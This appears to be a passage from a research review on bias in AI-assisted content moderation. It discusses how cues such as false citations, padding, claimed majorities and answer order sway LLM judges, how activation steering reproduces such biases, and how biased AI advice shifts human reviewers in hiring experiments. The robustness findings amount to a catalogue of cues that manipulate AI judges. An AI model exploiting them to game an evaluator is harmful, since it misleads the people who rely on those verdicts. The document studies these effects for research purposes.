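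Researchers can test whether judgments are correct by using cases in which neutral is the only right answer. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models compare a text with itself. One model rated the copies as tied in 96% of these comparisons and another in nearly 100%. The third did so in only 42% and mostly picked whichever copy came first. A moderation experiment could include disputes in which the parties contradict each other and neither offers evidence. If AI suggestions made neutral answers less common in those disputes, the extra decisiveness would clearly be a fault.

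### What to report

Researchers who have two verdicts from the same judge on each case should publish the full transition table, with the number of cases in each row. In their study of labelled summaries, Tapwal and colleagues separately measure increases in verdicts for the side the label favours, for the other side and for a tie. But they calculate these from overall shares, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Their main measure is a proportion of all the increases, so it can reach its maximum even when very few verdicts change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measures the number of verdict changes beyond those expected by chance separately from the shift toward the side with the cue.

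When different people judge the two versions of a case, as in the Dianping experiment, researchers cannot track how each person's answer changes between versions. They can instead report the share of each answer for original and altered cases, with and without AI. They should report support for each side separately, because a fall in neutral answers means something different when both sides gain than when only one does.

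It also helps to report how often judges take a side separately from which side they choose. In the invented example at the start of this section, greater decisiveness raises the share of reviewers who take a side from 62% to 81%, while the share of those reviewers who support the merchant falls from 61% to 60%. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found an extreme case among models that rated answers to workplace tasks. Llama-3.3-70B ranked one answer above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs on which human workers had a preference. When it did, it agreed with the workers 63% of the time. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy across all these pairs was 51%, barely better than guessing.

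The answer options must stay the same too. Gondara and colleagues tested three models with five response formats, including accept or reject, a five-point rating and a score out of 100. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often two answers received the same score, and the model for less than 1%. If people working alone answered on a five-point scale and a model gave a score out of 100, a difference in ties would be weak evidence that one was more decisive than the other.

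Researchers should analyse the answers with an ordinal model, which is designed for ordered categories, because ordinary averages can make greater decisiveness look like amplification. Suppose answers are scored −1, 0 or 1, and a cue raises the average lean from 0.2 to 0.5 both with and without AI. If people alone answer neutrally unless their lean passes ±1, their average score rises by 0.14. If people with AI answer neutrally unless their lean passes ±0.25, their average score rises by 0.22. The cue's effect on the scores is about 50% larger with AI, although its effect on the lean is the same.

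Researchers commonly analyse ordered answers as if they were measurements. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke surveyed articles that mentioned Likert scales, the kind used in the Dianping experiment, in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers this way. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can lead researchers to report effects that do not exist or to miss real ones.

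An ordinal model still has to let the thresholds change. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose one for comparing human and AI graders. In its simplest version, the two kinds of grader can differ in their average lean but share the same thresholds, so it cannot represent a difference in decisiveness. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery*, a survey analysis, includes a model that estimates thresholds separately for rural and urban respondents. For moderation, a suitable model would be

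lean = β₁·AI + β₂·cue + β₃·(AI × cue) + person terms + dispute terms

log *t* = α₀ + α₁·AI + α₂·cue + α₃·(AI × cue)

where ±*t* are the thresholds around neutral and the other variables are the same as in the earlier mixed-effects model. The logarithm keeps *t* above zero. β₃ is again the change in the bias. A negative α₁ means that AI makes people more decisive in the original cases, and a negative α₃ means that it does so even more when the cue is present. The model could also include which party used the cue and which side the advice supported.

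A five-point scale also has a threshold between mild and strong support on each side. These two thresholds help distinguish greater decisiveness from a wider spread of leanings. If reviewers only become more willing to choose a side, mild answers should increase and strong ones should stay about as common. If advice pushes their leanings further apart, strong answers should become more common on both sides too.

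## How language models respond to the same cues when they judge alone

No language model judged the disputes in Li and colleagues' Dianping experiment, so the experiment cannot show whether a threat or a quoted rule would sway one. If a model were swayed, its suggestions could pass the bias on to reviewers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on their own, but many had them judge answers to questions instead of disputes or posts. None of the studies included threats or quoted platform rules, the cues that most clearly influenced people in the Dianping experiment. They did include false citations, extra length, emotional tone, claimed majorities and changes of order, which resemble other cues from that experiment.

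### Citations, length, tone and majorities

The most recent of these studies, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compares 15 judges. Seven are language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Each read two answers to a question, wrote a short explanation and named the better answer. The other eight are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. All 15 judges received the same 13,251 altered prompts, with instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers.

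The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often judges chose an answer when it carried the cue. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result in its group.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Five language models of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citation on the better answer | +6 | −39 to −32 | −38 to −3 |
| False citation on the worse answer | +12 | −36 to −14 | −19 to −6 |
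| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −19 to −10 | −14 to +5 |
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +6 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −77 to −55 | −76 to −45 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | −4 to −1 | −6 to 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | +17 | +1 to +9 | +4 to +27 |

Adding false citations or padding to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it more often but made all five newer language models choose it less often. Tone and padding had small effects on how often the newer models chose the worse answer, partly because they rarely chose it even without these cues.

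Some of these shifts may be reasonable. GPT-4 Turbo invented the citations, and some were implausible, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest, so marking down an answer that included one is not obviously a mistake. The emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear, and clarity was part of what made the better answer better. The researchers point out that only human judgments of the same answers could show whether the rewrites changed more than the tone.

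Claims that a majority favored one answer are a cleaner cue, and they had little effect on the newer language models' verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 explained that popularity does not measure accuracy, yet such claims changed about 6 in 100 of its verdicts, after subtracting the number that changed when the researchers sent the same prompt again. By the same measure, swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for any 2026 language model, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

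A model's bias also depends on how developers turn it into a judge. Beyond the changes expected by chance, a claimed majority changed 6 in 100 verdicts by the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 by two typed decision models built on it. The extra bias could come from the retraining, the format of the request or the missing explanation, and the study does not separate these causes. A platform therefore has to test the system it actually uses, because results for the underlying model may be very different.

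Cues mostly changed verdicts that the models were unsure of. When tone and citations on the better answer are excluded, typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The excluded cues also reversed confident verdicts, so a reviewer could not assume that a confident model's advice was free of their influence.

### How the placement of a cue can hide a bias

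A bias can look like an improvement in accuracy if an experiment puts the cue only on worse answers. For the median typed decision model, putting a false citation on the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, because the model avoided the answer with the citation. Putting one on the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used cues that mostly favoured the worse answer if they had the expected effect. They tested 18 judges, most of them older than those in the previous study, with 12 kinds of cue and between 291 and 500 pairs of answers per cue. People had already said which answer in each pair was better. For cues such as length and tone, a language model added the feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. The researchers then measured

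bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that became wrong / all originally correct verdicts

The table shows this rate for six of the judges and the number of changes in each direction. The last column is the change in accuracy, calculated from those counts.

| Judge | Sensitivity rate | Correct → wrong | Wrong → correct | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 points |
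| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | −2.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | −4.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 291 of its 727 wrong verdicts (40%) after the researchers added cues that should have made it more likely to be wrong. Some of these changes may be random. Others could come from penalizing the cue, since a judge that marks down citations or padding will choose the better answer more often in this design. The researchers also kept rewritten pairs only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict still matched the human preference, which may have left pairs that were easier to judge. A low sensitivity rate therefore shows that a cue rarely moves a judge toward the worse answer, but the cue may still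 have a strong effect toward the better one.

The rates also depend on the benchmark. A claimed majority made 43.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts wrong in this test, but changed only 15% of its verdicts beyond chance in the other study. In this benchmark, accuracy was a poor guide to bias. Two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, but their sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

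### Reproducing a bias inside a model

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven language models that scored answers from 1 to 10, using favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points. The researchers compare this difference to negativity bias in people, but their average for favourable cues leaves out two kinds that lowered scores instead of raising them.

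A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score Llama-3.1-8B gave it by 1.56 points, but a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. As in Tapwal and colleagues' test of labelled summaries, most of the shift came from the presence of a note, which lowered the score by 1.01 points, while the majority's opinion moved it roughly 0.55 points up or down.

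The researchers then looked for the source of the shifts inside three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for original and altered answers to find the direction in which a cue moved them. They then changed the activations in one layer by

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

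where *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is the direction associated with the cue, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction while the model read an unaltered answer produced a biased score, although the text contained no cue. Subtracting it while the model read an altered answer brought the score back close to the original.

An equally large change in a random direction had less than about a tenth of the effect of a change in the cue's own direction. Using a different cue's direction had less than half the effect of using the cue's own, but still several times the effect of a random direction. The cues therefore seem to work through partly shared and partly separate internal features.

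This is good evidence that these directions can cause biased scores. The researchers don't claim that cues affect scores only through these directions. They estimated the directions from cases in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points, so the results are most informative about strong effects. An internal direction also doesn't show whether the bias came from general text, human ratings or something else in the training.

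The same measurements could help detect biased advice. A simple predictor based on them estimated whether a model would give an altered answer a lower score. On three sets of questions that the researchers had not used to build it, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen answer whose score fell than to one whose score did not. A language model that only read the text had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. But the method requires access to a model's activations, which companies that use a model through another firm's service usually lack.

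### Comparisons with people

No people judged the same altered answers in these tests, so the tests do not show whether models are more biased than people. Two studies compare bias in models and people for other kinds of judgment. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) examines judgments of character from faces, although such judgments have little or no basis in reality. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tests five models on invented legal cases and on short stories about victims.

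| Cue and judgment | People | Models | Materials | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent-looking face: chosen as more competent | 63% (estimated) | 88% to 96% | Same faces | Human ratings converted into choices |
| Victim of minor harm: rise in moral character rating | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points | Rewritten story | Treated as the same |
| Prestigious company: size of award against it | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | Past cases for people, one altered case for models | Ratio of awards |
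| High-status defendant: extra prison time | 8 months | −3 to +13 months | Case based on earlier research | Sentence length |
| Expert from a less prestigious university: rise in likelihood of a death sentence | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points | New case based on earlier research | Treated as the same |

The faces came from earlier research that had altered computer-generated portraits to make them look more or less competent. GPT-4o made 600 choices between two versions of a face and picked the expected one 87.8% of the time. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview picked it 94.3% and 95.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it 89.0% of the time.

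People had rated the faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, so Lehr and colleagues had to estimate how often they would have chosen each face. They used a method based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. In its simplest form,

share choosing A = Φ((average for A − average for B) / spread of the difference)

where Φ is the same function as in the threshold model for neutral answers. For the most different pairs, the estimate for people was 64%, which implies that the averages were 0.36 spreads apart. GPT-4o's 98% implies 2.05 spreads, almost six times as much.

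Like *d_z*, this ratio increases when the bias is larger or when judgments vary less. A person choosing between two faces applies the same standard to both, so if the spread of human ratings included differences between strict and lenient raters, the method would underestimate people's bias too.

GPT-4o also rated some of the faces on the original nine-point scale. The altered features explained 81.0% of the variance in its ratings and 3.6% in people's. But this comparison has the same problem, because repeated ratings by one model can vary much less than ratings by many people. Lehr and colleagues say that neither comparison exactly replicates the human studies. Face shape influenced GPT-4o's judgments far more predictably than people's, and probably more strongly.

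Liu's comparison is looser because it compares models' answers to altered material with human averages from earlier studies. Liu changed the names, settings and numbers to keep the models from recognising the published versions. Each model answered each version only ten times, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers for two of the three kinds of prestige. The human figure for company prestige comes from past court cases, in which prestigious companies may have differed from others in size or conduct.

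The models generally showed a larger virtuous-victim effect than people, meaning they rated someone as more moral just because another person had harmed them. In one story, a classmate either returns a student's iPad undamaged or breaks it. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the student 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke it, while people rated the student 0.5 points higher. The halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgments, was mostly smaller in the models than in people. However, Gemini's company awards differed about as much as the human benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.1 gave the high-status defendant about 13 extra months.

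Liu also reports that models, unlike people, did not rate victims of sexual assault lower if they had first consented to intimacy. But the two models that rated victims both with and without earlier consent gave each the maximum of 9.0, and a ceiling like this can hide a small penalty. One of the two also gave the maximum to the woman in the version without an assault, so her rating could not have risen when she was assaulted.

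Nahar and colleagues tested the effect of authorship labels on people and models using the same comments, and found a bias only in people. Together with the results for faces, victims and prestige, this suggests that some cues bias models more than people and others bias them less. A model's advice may therefore be biased even though the model has no personal stake in a case, and its biases may differ from those of its users.

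### Identical insults aimed at different groups

In moderation, the target of an insult can act as a cue. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 55 hateful phrases with 125 groups and calls to action to produce 958,500 sentences. Seven moderation systems scored each sentence, either directly on a scale from 0 to 1 or on another scale that the researchers converted to it. The average scores for two of the groups show why overall strictness and the effect of a cue should be measured separately.

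| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Google Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Each column shows how high the systems score the same sentences. Mistral's service gives very high scores to both groups, so it looks strict, but this leaves almost no room for a difference between them. Each row shows how a system's scores change when the target changes. This change is by far the largest for OpenAI's service. Scores are harder to compare between systems, because some measure confidence that a sentence breaks a rule and others measure how hateful or toxic it is.

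Even a large difference between groups is not always a bias. If a rule protects people from attacks on their religion but not on their political views, a moderator should treat the two kinds of attack differently. The group names also included slurs, which are offensive in themselves. Researchers can call the effect of a target a bias only if they compare groups that the rule protects equally and describe them in equally neutral words.

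The final decision depends on a threshold as well as a score. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that Mistral's service flags anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, for every group. The general-purpose language models gave a score and a separate yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no" varied by group. For Mistral Large, that threshold was around 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. These figures are tentative because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. Still, they show that a cue can affect the threshold, so an audit of scores alone could miss a bias in the verdicts.

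The researchers also tested positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, whereas OpenAI's gave it 0.02 to 0.03. A platform may well want to remove such praise under a rule against extremism, but the example shows that a group's name can almost determine a system's hate speech score.

No people rated these sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' judgments with human perceptions.

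### Political personas

An experiment can also keep the posts the same and change the judge. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes how its researchers gave six language models 400 personas with strong political views and asked them to identify hateful texts and memes. The personas changed precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flagged), but did not significantly change overall accuracy.

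A different threshold for flagging posts could produce this pattern. Suppose half of 1,000 posts are hateful. A lenient judge flags 350 of the hateful posts and 50 harmless ones, while a strict judge flags 450 and 150. Both judge 800 posts correctly, but the strict judge has higher recall (90% against 70%) and lower precision (75% against 87.5%). A difference in threshold alone would not favour either political side.

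However, the researchers also found that left-wing personas were more sensitive to hate against the left, and right-wing personas to hate against the right. A general threshold cannot explain this, because which personas are more sensitive depends on the target. This is evidence that instructions can give a model a partisan bias, but it does not show which side, if any, the model favours without a persona.

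### Users, AI and professional moderators on the same comments

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared the decisions of a working moderation system with those of its users. The study used ten real comments from AOL, with two examples each of violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. The 863 participating users chose to publish 66% of the comments on average. The AI system had initially approved seven of the ten, and professional moderators approved five.

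Users agreed with the AI 64.7% of the time and with the professionals 54.3% of the time. Much of this gap arises because users and the AI both published more often than the professionals did. If publication rates had been the same but the individual decisions unrelated, users would have agreed with the AI about 56% of the time and with the professionals about 50%, a difference that accounts for roughly 6 of the 10 points. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low in both comparisons, at 0.19 with the AI and 0.09 with the professionals.

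The remaining difference depends on the four comments on which the AI and the professionals disagreed. Users mostly sided with the AI on three and were almost evenly split on the fourth. Barnoy calculated a narrow confidence interval for users' closer agreement with the AI, but it accounts only for variation among users, so it can't establish whether they would also agree more with the AI on ten other comments.

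The three decisions also had different purposes. When the AI published a comment, it sent the comment to a professional for checking, so its choice was provisional. The professionals worked within that process and may have known what the AI had decided, whereas users saw only the text. Nobody altered the comments, so the study shows how permissive each judge was but not how cues influenced their decisions.

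### How training labels carry norms into a classifier

A model can acquire both thresholds and cue effects from the people who label its training data. A simple classifier shows how. It estimates

log-odds of "toxic" = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* measures how prominent a word or phrase is in the comment and each *b* is a number that the training process chooses to fit the labels. If annotators are strict in general, the classifier can match them with a higher *b*₀. If they label comments toxic because of a harmless word, that word gets a higher weight, and the classifier will then hold it against new comments as well.

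Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, used this kind of classifier to study whether models inherit their annotators' norms. Using a set of 100,000 ratings of Wikipedia comments, they trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested all thirty on new comments rated by each group. For the comments each group considered toxic, the table shows the share that the classifiers flagged.

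| Training labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Classifiers trained on men's labels and classifiers trained on women's labels both detected a larger share of the comments that men considered toxic than of those that women considered toxic. The gap was 4 percentage points, while the choice of training labels made a difference of only 1 point. If the classifiers had inherited distinct male and female norms, each kind should have done best on labels from its own group. The gap may have arisen because women's labels were harder to predict. Women agreed with each other less than men did, and fewer women had rated each comment, so their averages were probably noisier.

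The classifiers learned some differences between their annotators. Men rated comments as slightly more toxic on average than women did, and classifiers trained on men's labels gave more weight to most of the strongest offensive terms. The share of non-toxic comments that the classifiers correctly left alone was similar for men's and women's labels, so the results don't support Binns and colleagues' claim that both kinds of classifier wrongly flagged more comments that women found inoffensive.

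The experiment varied the training labels, which a test of inheritance requires, but the groups' norms differed too little for a strong test. It also did not alter any comments, so it cannot show whether a classifier inherits a response to a particular cue. Its classifiers learned only from the labels, whereas a language model has already learned from a large amount of other text. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that this earlier training can matter more than later finetuning.

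Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence about newer models. They also tried to remove biases through training, by creating examples in which the worse answer contained a misleading cue and training judges to reject it. The judges became less sensitive to such cues and largely kept their general ability to compare answers. Training on past decisions by biased moderators could plausibly make a model more sensitive to such cues, but the researchers did not test this.

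## How advice changes a human reviewer's bias

A biased suggestion affects a decision only if the reviewer gives it some weight. The blending formula from the discussion of cue-blind advice also applies to a single judgment:

final judgment = (1 − *w*) × own judgment + *w* × advice

For yes-or-no decisions, the weight *w* can be the share of cases in which the reviewer copies the advice instead of deciding alone. If *w* is the same with and without the cue, the assisted cue effect is still a weighted average of the cue's effects on the reviewer and on the advice, with weight *w* on the advice.

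Suppose reviewers give the advice a weight *w* of 0.4, and an irrelevant rule moves unassisted reviewers 0.5 points toward the merchant. If the rule doesn't affect the advice, it moves assisted reviewers 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points. If the rule also moves the advice 0.8 points toward the merchant, the assisted effect is 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 points.

If a reviewer gives advice a constant weight, the advice amplifies a bias only when the cue affects the advice more than it affects the reviewer. The weight determines the size of the change but not its direction. Cue-blind advice removes the bias completely only if the reviewer copies it every time. In the Dianping experiment, the suggestions were cue-blind, but Li and colleagues still found that five cues significantly affected the people who received the suggestions.

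The formula helps interpret experiments, but it is not a finding about how people think. It treats the reviewer's own judgment as fixed, although advice can also change how the reviewer reads a case, and repeated advice may have lasting effects.

### When a cue changes trust in the advice

A cue might also change how much reviewers trust the advice. If the weight is *w* in the original cases and rises by Δ*w* when the cue is present, the assisted cue effect gains a third term:

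assisted cue effect = (1 − *w*) × human effect + *w* × advice's effect + Δ*w* × (advice − own judgment)

The bracket compares the advice on the altered case with the reviewer's own judgment of that case. The last term is the average of this product across many disputes.

Suppose unassisted reviewers are neutral on average in the original disputes and lean 0.5 points toward the merchant when the merchant quotes a rule. The advice doesn't change when the rule is quoted, and it scores half of the disputes +1 and the other half −1. For simplicity, the reviewers' own judgments are the same in both halves. Reviewers give the advice a weight of 0.4 in the original disputes, and the table shows what happens if the quoted rule changes that weight.

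| Effect of the rule on trust | Weight of pro-merchant advice | Weight of pro-consumer advice | Assisted cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| More trust in all advice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| More trust in pro-merchant advice only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Much more trust in pro-merchant advice, much less in pro-consumer advice | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

A uniform rise in trust reduces the lean toward merchants because balanced advice averages zero, so giving it more weight pulls judgments toward zero. Advice can amplify the lean only if trust rises more where the advice favours the merchant, and even that may not be enough. In the third row, the effect is 0.35, still below the 0.50 for people working alone.

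Showing that a quoted rule makes people trust AI more is therefore not enough. Some participants in the Dianping interviews took the suggestions as proof that someone had checked the facts. This could amplify a bias by making the rule itself more convincing, which in the formula would change the reviewer's own judgment, not the weight.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

The best evidence on the effect of biased advice comes from a hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which participants chose him,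 so in every remaining scenario participants had picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

All the candidates were men. Their names and memberships, for example in a Black student association, signalled their race. For each job, the researchers used the four work histories that had received the most similar ratings from other people who rated them without this information. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

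Each participant judged one scenario without AI, then three with simulated AI recommendations in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, Wilson and colleagues ran résumés through three language models and copied the rates at which the models preferred White candidates, 74% for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status ones.

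The researchers also reversed each bias. Severe advice either matched the stereotype, by recommending White candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status jobs, or did the opposite. The moderate advice they call stereotypical favoured White candidates for both kinds of job, because the real models did. The table therefore groups the results by which candidates the advice favoured, and shows the estimated probability that participants chose more White candidates than others.

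| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no clear preference for either group. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group it recommended. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could affect comparisons with it, which makes neutral advice a better baseline. Compared with neutral advice, severely biased advice moved choices by 31 to 42 percentage points, and all four shifts were significant. With moderately biased advice, two of the four shifts were significant.

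Under the weighting formula, the results for severe bias imply weights of about 0.81 for high-status jobs and between 0.67 and 0.74 for low-status ones. Participants relied on the advice but did not always copy it.

### What the reversed recommendations show

The reversed recommendations help to show whether the bias came from the advice or from participants' own stereotypes. If participants had seen only advice that matched the stereotype and had chosen White candidates for high-status jobs, they might have been following the advice, or they might have felt freer to act on a stereotype they already held because an AI agreed with it. When the advice was reversed, following it and acting on the stereotype meant making opposite choices. Participants followed the advice, and for high-status jobs the implied weight was the same in both directions, which a shared stereotype cannot explain.

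This is strong evidence that participants' decisions inherited bias from the advice, but it does not mean that participants adopted a racial preference. Someone who copied the recommendations without noticing anyone's race would have made the same choices. Participants' scores on a test of implicit associations between race and status did not help predict their decisions, and neither did their stated beliefs about the groups.

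People also had limited insight into how the advice influenced them. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when severe advice favoured non-White candidates. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe advice that matched the stereotype changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe advice that reversed it changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is familiar. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave these ratings after making their choices, which may have influenced the ratings.

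The researchers tested a possible remedy by having some participants take the implicit association test before the hiring task instead of after it. Taking the test first seemed to make people choose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often. The effect of task order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The researchers found no significant evidence that the test's effect depended on the advice. Taking the test first may have changed people's own preferences slightly without making them less likely to follow a biased AI.

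### Why hiring results may not carry over to moderation

The qualified candidates were about equally good by design, so participants had little besides the recommendation to help them choose. They could follow it without overruling an opinion of their own. A moderator who has read both sides of a dispute may already have a view, and evidence such as a receipt or a photograph can contradict the advice. The weight of advice in moderation could therefore be much lower than 0.8.

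The experiment also forced participants to favour one group, whereas a moderator can often give a neutral answer. Each participant saw each kind of advice only once, so had little chance to notice a pattern. A moderator who sees hundreds of suggestions a week might notice that they always favour merchants, or might stop checking them.

People working alone showed no significant racial bias in this experiment, so it is about AI introducing a new bias. It cannot show what happens when reviewers already respond to the same cue as the advice, which is when amplification is possible.

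### Why some models influence people more than others

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used real models. Its data come from 2019, before today's language models existed. Participants read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to people in a given occupation. The other four belonged to people in an occupation easily confused with it, as surgeons are with physicians. Men and women were equally common in both groups.

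Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based on which words appeared in the biography, or from chance. The screen looked the same in each case. The table shows bias in percentage points for three of the six occupations. Positive numbers mean the judge correctly identified a larger share of the women than of the men. An asterisk marks a significant difference between women and men (p < 0.01).

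| Occupation | People alone | Neural network | People with neural network | Word model | People with word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

Both models helped people identify the right candidates. But Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced people's bias while the word model caused it, most clearly for surgeons.

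The results for the word model fit the weighting formula, since each joint bias lies between the human's and the model's or matches the model's. The results for the neural network fit less well. For paralegals, people alone had a bias of 9 points and the network had 11, but together they had only 3, which no fixed weighted average of the two can produce. People may have followed the network selectively, or the low figure may be due to chance.

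The apparent changes in bias could well be due to chance, because the researchers tested for bias within each condition, not for a change in bias between conditions. The claims about the Dianping suggestions have the same weakness. The random recommendations illustrate the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, because they had no significant bias for surgeons, yet people who received them had a bias of −13 points.

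The evidence that people treated the models differently is stronger. People followed the word model's wrong recommendations 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. They followed the neural network's wrong recommendations 50% to 66% of the time, about the same as for random recommendations. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word model's choices easier to understand. Another possible explanation is that misleading words in a biography lead both the word model and human readers to the same wrong answer, so people would have made many of these mistakes alone. The researchers found that people working alone agreed with both models about equally often, but they compared all decisions, not only the ones the models got wrong.

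In moderation, the spread of an AI tool's bias therefore depends on how often reviewers accept its biased suggestions, and their overall trust in the tool is a poor guide to this. A suggestion that treats a quoted rule as evidence may be especially hard to reject, because the rule also looks like evidence to the reviewer.

### Effort and attitudes to AI

The design of a review tool can also change how often people overrule it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves, a method called a Wizard-of-Oz study. Each participant saw ten tables and said whether the AI's figure for each was correct.

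Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues call missing an error undercorrection and rejecting a correct figure overcorrection. Overall, these participants were slightly more accurate than the others (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), but accuracy was unchanged in an analysis that controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

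The requirement therefore made people more passive without making them less accurate. Its effect on bias would depend on whether the AI's suggestions are biased. When overruling an AI takes extra work, reviewers give its advice more weight and pass on more of any bias it has. If the advice is cue-blind, the extra work would reduce the influence of the reviewers' own bias. Extra work attached to only one verdict, such as a form that moderators fill in only when they remove a post, would favour the other verdict whatever the AI recommends.

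Beck and colleagues propose making correction easier by having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another supply the corrections. Their results give some reason to expect more rejections under this arrangement, but the researchers did not test it. If reviewers rejected more suggestions, they would also reject more correct ones.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance more strongly than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain part of the result.

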